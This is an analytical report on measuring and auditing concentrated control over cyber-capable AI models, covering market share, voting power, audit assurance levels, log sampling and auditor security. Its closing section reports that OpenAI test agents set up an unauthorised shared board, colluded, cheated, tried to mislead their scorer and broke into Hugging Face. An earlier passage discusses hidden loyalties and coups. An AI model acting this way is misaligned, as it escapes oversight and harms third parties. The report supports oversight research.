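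The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two main views of what stops power from being arbitrary. One is that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, must reliably control it. The other is that the affected people must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates the second view with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob has power over her, but on her terms. Published admission rules that a company could not quietly change would go some way towards making its power acceptable on the first view. They would not be enough on the second, because the hospitals and their patients had no part in writing them.

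Some critics, including Robert Goodin and Ian Carter, think Pettit is only describing security from interference in obscure terms. If so, a supplier that is very unlikely to abuse its position would pose little problem. Pettit replies that people with an exceptionally kind master may be fairly secure but still have a master. Even if the critics are right, a structural assessment is useful because outsiders have little else to go on when estimating how secure a company's customers will be in five years.

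The comparison with a master is imperfect because, unlike slaves, many customers can leave, and refusing to sell something is milder than taking it away. Pettit's argument applies best to users who depend on a model and have no alternative, and to people whose systems a company could attack even though they have never dealt with it. It also applies to governments, since Pettit warns that an unconstrained state may subject people to more domination than the dangers it is meant to guard against.

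His followers think a master's power over others can be reduced either by limiting what he can do at will or by making others less dependent on him. Of the four measures below, market share and replacement time describe dependence, while voting power and the number of people who must agree describe what a few people can do at will.

### Market share, and who really supplies the model

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

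HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, describes a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, officials presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves a market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points.

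Suppose three firms supply cyber-capable models with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squared shares, is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. If the second firm only resells the first firm's model, that model accounts for 80% of supply, and the index rises to 6,400 + 400 = 6,800, equivalent to about 1.5 firms. This increase of 3,000 points is thirty times the rise that would worry officials reviewing a merger, although no merger has taken place and customers still see three brands.

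Resale is common. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so a bank that uses two cloud providers for safety may still depend on one developer. European financial regulators already look for this kind of hidden dependence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024), they assess a technology supplier's subcontractors as well as the supplier, and consider whether different suppliers rely on the same subcontractors.

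Whether to count a reseller separately from the developer depends on which power is being measured. If the reseller runs its own copy of the weights under a contract that the developer cannot end, customers can keep working during a dispute, so 3,800 is the right figure for the power to cut off access. The developer still decides what the next model can do, so the figure for that power is 6,800.

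The index is easy to compute but has serious gaps. Its result depends on what one counts. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike failure hit fewer than 1% of Windows machines, yet it disrupted airports and hospitals, so a share of essential services would be more informative here than a share of devices or revenue. The 1,800 threshold comes from concerns about competition, and nobody has shown that it marks a danger point for security. The index also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because they have no market.

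### Voting power

Shareholders' voting power often differs greatly from the percentage of shares they hold. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published a way to measure this power in 1965. The method is to list every combination of voters that could pass a motion and count, for each voter, the combinations that would fail if that voter left. A voter's power is that count divided by the sum of all voters' counts.

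Under a simple majority rule, someone who holds 50.1% of the votes has all the power, because every winning combination includes that person and no other voter can change the outcome. A 50.1% share therefore gives as much power as 99%, which is why it matters that Anthropic's co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most questions. With five equal holders, each is decisive when exactly two of the other four vote in favor. This happens in six combinations for each holder, or 30 in total, so each has a fifth of the power.

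The measure also shows how much power investors can gain by agreeing to vote together. In one of the US investment committee's examples, an American investor has half the votes and five foreign investors have a tenth each. If the five act independently, the American has 31/36 of the power, or 86%, and each foreigner has under 3%. If they vote as a block, the block and the American have half each, because neither can pass anything without the other. Voting as a block therefore raises the foreigners' combined power from 14% to 50% without any shares changing hands. The committee does not calculate voting power, but it reaches a compatible result that the five control the company if they have an informal arrangement to act together, but not otherwise.

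An assessor has to read the contracts before calculating anything. In another of the committee's examples, two partners hold 49% each and a third holds 2%, but the partnership agreement gives the 2% partner sole authority over all important matters, so only that partner has control. A calculation based on voting shares alone would give each partner a third of the power, because any two could outvote the other. Banzhaf's method also treats every combination of voters as equally likely, which is unrealistic when two of them are old friends.

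### How hard a supplier is to replace

A company with most of the market has less power over its customers if they can quickly switch to a rival. Financial regulators in the EU and UK apply this idea in their criteria for designating critical third parties, which are suppliers that regulators supervise directly because so many essential services depend on them.

To pass the first stage of the EU criteria, a supplier must support critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in some category, such as insurers, and those firms must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. It must also serve institutions that matter to the whole financial system, such as one very large global institution or three large national ones. Finally, it must be hard to replace, which means that at least 10% of a category's firms have no alternative supplier with the capacity to provide the same service,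 or that at least 10% would find it highly difficult to switch. Regulators then judge how severe an interruption would be and how far the affected firms depend on one another.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the data come from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, had 19 entries, including cloud, data-centre and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

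British officials rely more on judgement. Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the ministry may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are, and how many and what types of firms use them. According to Hellios (2023), a company that summarised the plans, the regulators who advise the Treasury proposed in 2023 to weigh how easily customers could switch suppliers in time. The Treasury expects each case to take around six months, and the supplier can argue against designation.

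The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) reports that Britain designated its first four critical third parties in July 2026: units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), but no specialist AI developer was among the four. Designation depends on what would happen to others if the service stopped, and doesn't imply that the company has done anything wrong. That makes these rules probably the closest existing model for a structural assessment of AI companies.

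The criteria would need some changes for cyber-capable models. A bank that switches cloud providers mostly has to move data and software, but one that loses access to a gated model also needs another developer's permission to use its model. Even an excellent rival model is no substitute if its developer refuses the bank access. Replacement time should therefore be measured from when access stops until the user is doing the same work as well as before, including the time taken by vetting, contracts and technical changes.

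That time means little unless it is compared with how long the user can manage without the service. A power company could perhaps skip routine scans for a month, but it may have only hours if intruders are already in its network. Operators can test the estimate by working with the alternative supplier for a week, which would be more reliable than asking either supplier.

### The fewest people who must agree

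Companies make some decisions, such as suspending a hospital's account, without a shareholder vote. An assessor can measure concentration of control over these decisions by finding the smallest number of people who could carry one out without anyone else's agreement. This measure is most useful for decisions to cut off access, withhold a flaw from those who could fix it, or use an unreleased model.

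A similar measure exists for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin. Srinivasan and Lee's *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017) proposed the "minimum Nakamoto coefficient", which is the smallest number of entities someone would have to compromise to control any one of a blockchain's essential subsystems. The security firm Trail of Bits defines the coefficient more broadly, as the fewest entities needed to disrupt a system. The closer the coefficient is to one, the more centralised the system.

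Counting people inside an AI company in this way is an illustration, not an established method, and there seems to be no research on whether low counts lead to worse outcomes. For the count to be meaningful, three managers should count as one if the first can dismiss the other two and appoint obedient replacements. Formal authority and technical ability also need separate counts, because a single engineer may have the password even when company policy requires three signatures.

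A low number is not always bad. If someone is using a model to attack a hospital, one employee on night duty should be able to stop it. Taking the minimum, as Srinivasan and Lee do, would therefore mislead here, and an assessor should report the three decisions separately. Recording how long a decision stands before someone independent reviews it would also help, because one person's power to suspend an account for a day is much less worrying than the power to suspend it indefinitely.

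### An invented company

Calder is an invented developer in a country where 100 power companies, hospitals and banks use cyber-capable models. Calder supplies 50 of these organisations, Bexley supplies 30 and Dunmore supplies 20. Calder's founder and chief executive has 40% of the votes, and three investors have 20% each. Under company policy, the chief executive, the head of security and the head of research must all agree before Calder cuts off a customer, withholds information about a flaw or uses an unreleased model. Calder tells the assessor that unhappy customers can move to either rival in about six weeks.

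Calder's managers believe all of this is true, but the assessor finds more facts. Bexley resells Calder's model and could not run it if Calder ended the contract. One investor has given the founder the right to cast its votes. Dunmore's model is just as good, but Dunmore has room for only 30 more customers, and the others would probably wait five months for an open model of similar ability. The chief executive can dismiss both other managers at any time. An engineer on duty, acting alone, can suspend any account.

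| Measure | From Calder's description | After the assessor's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 3,800 | 6,800 |
| Founder's share of voting power (Banzhaf) | 50% | 100% |
| Customers left without a supplier if Calder stopped | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Longest replacement time | Six weeks | Five months |
| Fewest people who must agree to each of the three decisions | 3 | 1 |

At first, the founder can pass a motion with any one investor, and the three investors can pass one without the founder. The founder is decisive in six combinations and each investor in two, so the founder holds six of the twelve decisive positions, or half the voting power. With the extra 20%, the founder has 60% of the votes, and the remaining investors can no longer affect the outcome.

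If Calder disappeared, 80 customers would lose access, including Bexley's. Dunmore could take 30 of them, leaving 50 without a replacement. That is half of all customers, far above the European test's 10% threshold, although that test applies to categories of financial firms rather than to a mixture like this one.

These findings suggest changes without implying that the founder is untrustworthy. Calder could give Bexley a copy of the weights and a lasting right to run them. This would lower the index for access to 3,800 and reduce the maximum number of customers left without a supplier from 50 to 20, but it would also create a second place from which the weights could be stolen. The investor could take its votes back. Calder could also make any cutoff longer than a day require the agreement of an outsider who serves a fixed term and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. That would raise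 the count for long cutoffs to two and still let the night engineer stop an attack.

None of these changes improves every row of the table. Averaging the results into a single score would be a mistake, because a company could improve its average by recruiting more shareholders and still leave one person able to use an unreleased model in secret. The same method would work for a ministry that holds its own model, with a cabinet or committee in place of the shareholders.

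### Where intent still matters

Calder's table would look the same whether its founder was a conscientious engineer or was planning to overthrow the government. Some people consider this a fatal weakness. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats a deliberate seizure of power by a small group as a central danger of advanced AI. It describes three ways AI could make such a seizure easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into a model that appears to serve everybody. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that help in a coup, such as cyberattack.

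Much of the argument is still structural. People who wanted to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom could refuse. If AI systems do the work instead, fewer people have to agree, and the consent count measures how many. An assessor can also establish whether access is exclusive without knowing anyone's intentions.

Hidden loyalties are much harder to measure. A person who plans to misuse a model has a reason to make control look widely shared, and could keep all four measures at acceptable levels while the model secretly favours one user. An assessor can count the people who could alter the training without a colleague noticing. But only tests of the model and a search of the training records could show whether anyone has done so, and even those might miss it.

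A company's structure should probably determine the minimum checks it faces. Evidence of bad conduct can justify more, as a record of espionage does in the US rules on classified work. A good reputation should not justify fewer, because it is easy to cultivate and may belong to people who will have left by next year. Honest companies will therefore pay for some checks they did not need, as they already do with financial audits.

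### Does a lead of a few months count?

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in cyber capability, so control of that capability may not seem concentrated.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes abilities that have a ceiling from those that keep becoming more valuable without limit. An ability has a ceiling if, beyond a certain level, more computing power adds little that people care about. Followers eventually catch up in these abilities if their own hardware and methods keep improving exponentially, even at a slower rate than the leader's, though the leader may pull further ahead for a while first. Restricting followers' access to computing power only delays them. In abilities without a ceiling, a company or country that can keep increasing its spending on computing can stay ahead permanently.

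Cyber capability seems to have features of both. A given version of a program contains a limited number of flaws, and once a cheaper model can find all the serious ones, a better model adds little. But programmers keep writing new code, and an attacker only has to be better than the defender at the time of the attack. The objection is therefore quite strong for old, stable software that its owners have thoroughly repaired, and weaker for everything else.

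A few months is also a long time compared with a break-in, which can take hours, or fixing a serious flaw, which can take about two weeks. A company with a five-month lead can make many decisions in that time that nobody else can correct. If it does not disclose a flaw it finds, a rival's model may well find the same flaw by spring, but too late to help a hospital that criminals attack in January.

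How often the lead changes hands also matters. Suppose one company releases a new model every six months, and each model stays ahead for five. The company then leads for ten months of the year, although each lead is short. If two rivals take turns instead, each leads for only five months, and customers who can deal with both have a real alternative for much of the year. A Herfindahl-Hirschman index computed on a single day could be the same in both cases, so an assessor should also record how many of the past twelve months each company led.

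## What would an outside auditor examine, and with what access?

The assessor of the fictional company Calder could read its contracts and see who had the power to dismiss whom. Outsiders with the same questions about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have to rely mostly on what those companies publish. An auditor would need access to the companies' private records, and the companies would want assurance that the auditor could keep them confidential.

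*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that seek access to advanced models. Governments want to assess a model before anyone else has it, defenders want to use it to find flaws, and independent evaluators want to test it so that others can judge how safe it is. An auditor shares the evaluators' purpose but needs access to more than the model, because questioning Mythos 5 would not reveal why Anthropic refused an applicant.

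### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such audits. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how to audit AI companies for safety and security. Several of his 47 co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures, so they stand to gain if auditing spreads. That is a reason to check their arguments, but they are also among the few people who have tried this kind of work.

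In the paper's plan, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The plan covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, and concentrates on models with secret weights. The leading open-weight models are recent enough to qualify, but only part of the plan applies to them.

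Under the plan proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; behaviour that the developer did not intend; failures of information security, such as theft of weights; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The plan was not designed for structural risks, the ways AI reshapes the society around it, so it only partly covers control of cyber-capable models. It clearly covers custody of the weights, but not whether the team that decides who gets access treats two hospitals alike. An audit of control has to extend the plan, although most of its methods carry over.

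### Why auditors should look at the whole company

An accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. For example, an auditor who examined only OpenAI's general model in August would have found that it refused nearly all advanced cyber requests, and would have missed GPT-5.6-Cyber, which complied with almost all of them.

Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe other ways to commit it. A company may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights insecurely. According to the paper, at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

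The auditors would examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and the way people make decisions. They would include unreleased models, because a model can cause harm inside a company that never sells it. They would also read minutes and incident reports and interview staff to find out who approved what. They may learn from an interview, for example, that engineers routinely skip a sign-off that the written policy requires.

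### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit deserves less trust than a three-year one, but both can reach the same reassuring conclusion. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust each audit.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; some private documents; written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Other systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
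| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside several models; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
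| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The level describes confidence in the findings, not how good the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The biggest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's statements for anything beyond the system under test. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, and could report that it had repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. AAL-4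 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

The January paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. It recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that had come within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. It projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

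Practice has since moved in that direction without clearly reaching AAL-2. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators working inside developers' offices, for three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. Those visits went deeper than AAL-1 in some respects but were far shorter than the months AAL-2 calls for. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic's promise is for an ongoing arrangement. If Anthropic keeps its promise and defines the scope broadly, its audits could reach AAL-2 fairly soon.

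The scope may be the harder part to secure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive its authors know of. It contrasts this with a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, which sets conditions for access to systems, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. An evaluator could meet that standard without speaking to the person who approves admissions.

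### An audit plan for control

Nobody seems to have published an audit plan for the powers involved in controlling cyber-capable models. The illustrative plan below applies the paper's approach to five of the areas where a company's decisions affect outsiders most. It would suit governments too.

| Subject | Typical claim | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission decisions | The company applies the same criteria to every applicant | Application files, reviewers' notes, internal messages, list of business ties | Decide a random set of cases again with names hidden |
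| Usage logs | The company records use and acts on violations | Session logs, alerts, suspensions, billing records | Read a random sample; run test sessions and look for them in the logs |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Staff use them only for approved work | List of all models, staff permissions, approvals, computing records | Trace random sessions back to an approval; match computing time to listed models |
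| Custody of weights | Only a few authorised people can copy them | List of every copy, key holders, access records | Try to move a harmless dummy file out; look for former staff who still have access |
| Undisclosed flaws | The company tells maintainers promptly, and nobody uses the flaws in the meantime | Database of findings with times, record of who opened each entry | Follow random findings from discovery to report; scan a few projects again |

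Anthropic publishes what an organisation needs for Red Team Access, so an auditor could test whether its decisions follow those requirements. The auditor could draw 200 decided applications, hide the names and any business ties, and ask two security specialists to decide each case from the requirements alone. The specialists' rate of disagreement with each other would be the baseline for judging how often they disagree with Anthropic. Suppose they disagreed with each other on 10% of the files and with Anthropic on 30%, and the applicants whom only Anthropic admitted were mostly large customers of its other products. That would not prove favouritism, but Anthropic would need to explain the pattern. The same test would work for OpenAI's separate approvals for GPT-6 Cyber.

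Where the US government takes part in a decision, as it does in Anthropic's top tier, the reasons may be secret, and the auditor could only count the decisions that rested on advice nobody would disclose. A bigger limit on the audit is the lack of a standard for judging decisions. If a company reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, almost any withdrawal complies with its policy, so an auditor can report how the company used that discretion but cannot call a decision wrong. Better criteria have to come from someone else, or from the company under pressure.

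**Unreleased models.** To test a claim about internal use, the auditor first needs a complete list of models, including unfinished versions. Computing records help with this, because training a large model takes so much hardware for so long that it is hard to hide from someone who can account for every machine. The records help much less with tracking how models are used, because an attack like Astra's on the Zero Energy network takes so little computing that a company could account for 99.99% of its total and still overlook an employee who ran one. To address that risk, the auditor has to check who has permission to use the model, whether a second person must approve, and whether anyone can switch off the recording of its use.

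**Weights.** To test OpenAI's statement that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the auditor would ask for a list of every copy, including any in data centres run by customers or cloud providers, and ask how many people must act together to decrypt one. If the policy requires three, an engineer can try to decrypt a dummy file alone to show whether that requirement is enforced.

**Flaws.** An auditor could check whether Anthropic worked through its backlog of unreported flaws in order of severity or prioritized software that Glasswing partners use. Most of this requires only dates, severity ratings and project names. One specialist could read a dozen complete entries on a company machine to confirm that they match their descriptions. Scanning a few projects again with the same model would show whether it finds serious flaws that are missing from the database. A model's results vary from run to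 run, so one missing entry would prove little.

An auditor would find it harder to determine whether anybody used an unfixed flaw, or passed it to an intelligence agency before the maintainers knew. A record of who opened each entry gives the auditor a list of people to interview, but it cannot show what they remembered or photographed.

An AAL-1 audit would settle none of these five subjects, because the auditor would depend mainly on written statements. AAL-2 should be enough for admissions, recorded use and the reporting of flaws. Only AAL-3 or AAL-4 could give much confidence that there are no unlisted models or further copies of the weights. Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about the missing evidence and report accordingly, as financial auditors may do. Without such a rule, a company with something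 to hide would do best to refuse.

### How many sessions must an auditor read?

A busy model may handle millions of sessions a month, too many to read, but a fairly small random sample reveals any reasonably common violation.

Suppose 1% of logged sessions break the rules. The chance that one randomly chosen session is clean is 0.99, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

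1 − 0.99ⁿ

This exceeds 95% at *n* = 299. The total number of sessions hardly matters as long as it is large, so a sample of 299 is enough whether the company logged a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million.

An auditor who finds no violations in a sample of 299 sessions can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but there could still be almost 10,000 violations in a million sessions. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation on reading it, which is doubtful when attackers and defenders ask for the same things. An auditor who recognises only four in five violations would need a sample of 373 sessions with none found to have the same confidence.

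Rare violations require far larger samples. The auditor needs 2,995 sessions if one in a thousand contains a violation, and about three million if one in a million does. Rare cases matter most for a cyber-capable model, since a single session might shut down a hospital. The remedy is to sample more heavily where violations are likely or would do most harm. Suppose the top access tier accounts for 1% of all sessions, a tenth of its sessions break the rules, and no other sessions do. A random sample of 299 sessions from the whole log would catch a violation only about 26% of the time, while 29 sessions drawn from the top tier would do so 95% of the time.

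An auditor who samples logs cannot find a violation that the company never logged, however large the sample. Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Charnock and colleagues report that, in the OpenAI investigation, the evaluators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because machines had reset or runs had ended early. The missing activity may differ from the rest. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests from which its models broke into another company's systems.

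The auditor therefore has to test the log before relying on it. It can run its own sessions through ordinary accounts that the logging staff do not know about, and check whether each one appears in the log. By the same arithmetic, if the system loses 1% of sessions at random, 299 test sessions give a 95% chance of noticing. The contract should explicitly allow these tests, so that the company does not suspend or sue the auditor for breaking its terms of use. The auditor can also compare the log with records that other people keep for other reasons, such as customers' bills or the machines' operating hours. Both methods work only for routes into the model that the auditor knows about. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding employees who reveal missing information, which may be the best way to learn of a route that appears in no record.

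### How auditors can avoid becoming a leak

An auditor who carried out this plan would learn where a company stores its weights, which customers have weak systems and which flaws nobody has fixed. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service might find a small audit firm easier to break into than OpenAI. Leaks can also happen without an intruder. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the complete files for its LLaMA model, including the weights, and they ended up on a public file-sharing network.

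That case appears in the most thorough study of the problem, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026). They ran a RUSI taskforce, supported by Google, that drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and security firms. The report distinguishes three levels of access. A black-box evaluator can only query the model, a grey-box evaluator sees some of its internal workings, and a white-box evaluator sees everything, including the weights. These levels are separate from the AALs, which describe how far to trust the result.

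The taskforce then rated each type of access against the ways it could go wrong: theft of the model, theft of the knowledge needed to rebuild it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work has ended. The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, rest partly on threats not yet seen in practice. In these ratings, the riskiest permission is to change a model's internals, because an intruder who took over the evaluator's account could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Stolen login details and access left open make every other risk worse.

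This is encouraging for an audit of control, which mostly involves reading records and rarely requires changing a model. The work could still do harm, however. The taskforce rates accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation results, even though they are among the least sensitive items it considered. It did not rate a list of unfixed flaws, which would surely deserve more care.

Most of the protections are ordinary security measures. The auditor gets access only to what the current task requires, logs in with a physical security key, and loses access automatically on a set date. The company checks the auditor's own security before the work begins, and the contract specifies when the auditor must destroy any data. In the taskforce's scheme, the developer is responsible for the technical measures, while responsibility for nearly all the procedures and contract terms is shared.

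For the most sensitive material, the auditor can work at the company's offices and take nothing away. Charnock and colleagues point out that other fields already do this. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, and someone logs each visit. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. A company can also divide the material, so that the person who studies the queue of flaws never sees how the company stores its weights. Software may eventually let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this inside specially protected processors, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

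Security measures can also give the company too much power over the audit. If the auditor works on a company laptop, in a company building with a company escort, managers may be able to see which files the auditor opens and prepare their answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that excessive control over an auditor's notes could undermine the audit's independence, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can neither watch nor influence. A reasonable compromise might be for a third party to keep the access records sealed and open them only if someone suspects a leak. This would let the company trace a leak without following the audit as it happens.

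### Cost, trade secrets and false confidence

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Continuous audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low. In the six-day OpenAI investigation, the AI models used to help read the records alone cost roughly $400,000. But even several times the AAL-2 estimate would be small next to the $1 billion OpenAI has committed to its programme for frontline defenders.

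Skilled people are scarcer than money. Few organisations can do this work, and each long audit takes staff away from testing new models. Company engineers also lose time explaining their systems and supervising visitors. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would help, and Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers so that more people can do audits. They concede that auditing will always be some burden, and that if it stays voluntary, careful companies will take it on while careless ones will not. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary audits, but hardly one against auditing itself.

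Companies have a stronger case when they worry about trade secrets. An auditor on the premises may overhear things unrelated to the audit, and may later take a job with a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and a similar rule could stop auditors from moving straight to a developer's competitors. Employees of AI companies can sometimes move directly to a rival, so an auditor under such a rule might be less of a risk than the company's own staff.

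Another reply is that auditors may need less access than they ask for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their size. Extra queries and computing mattered more than internal access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Detecting lies by four large language models required some access to their internal calculations, but deeper access added little. Deep access was decisive only in a test of whether the company had passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

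A company that refuses to show its model's internals can sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead, but this substitution works worst when the company itself might be cheating. The cheating and fairness experiments also used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for something like Astra. The substitution is of little use in an audit of control, because queries can't show who was refused access or who can copy the weights. An auditor needs records for that, and most of those records reveal nothing about how to build a better model. The trade-secrets objection is therefore weaker here than for audits of training methods, except where the secrets belong to customers.

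Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a company could remove details from a published audit report if they are sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to third parties, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" might cover almost anything embarrassing, so it matters who decides what qualifies. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to keep editorial control and to say whether any deletion affects their conclusions. Companies also fear that a court will demand the full report, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. A contract can require the auditor to warn the company and ask the court for confidentiality, but this does not remove the risk, and Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept it.

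False confidence is the most serious of these problems, because a weak audit can be worse than none if people relax after reading it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits that found many "external" assessments were only partly external. The developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Older industries have struggled for decades with the question of who should pay. The other defects are easier to fix, since a contract can let the auditor widen the scope and publish without permission.

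The assurance levels are meant to keep readers from trusting an audit too much. Each report would state its level, what the auditor did not examine, and why. This should help regulators, insurers and large customers, who will read the details, but it will probably help everyone else less. Investors have long tended to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, though auditors do not promise that. Similarly, a headline that a company "passed its audit" is unlikely to mention that the level was AAL-1.

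An audit can also give false confidence once it is out of date. If an auditor had checked admissions against the reasons for rejection that Anthropic listed in October, the findings would soon have described rules that the company no longer published. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a thorough review once or twice a year, a new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra one, and settings that change daily would be monitored by software. Charnock and colleagues would go further and keep evaluators inside the company permanently, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also discuss surprise visits, which nuclear and food inspectors already make. These would be particularly useful for checking the custody of weights, because a company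 that knows the auditor is coming can correct its list of key holders in an afternoon.

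## What have outside reviews of AI companies found so far?

Outsiders have so far reviewed AI companies only by invitation. The best-documented reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR is funded by donations and its policy is to take no payment for these assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its staff have since had much deeper access to the companies, though on terms the companies accepted.

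### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse the agents' behaviour. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

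Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data. On the last visit, in mid-August, it gave them a more complete set of transcripts, according to METR (2026). The final set had about 1,300 transcripts and included the agents' unedited written reasoning.

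According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. One agent had set up the board without permission after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat. They wrongly expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to mislead it. That was also the most common reason they gave for joining the attack.

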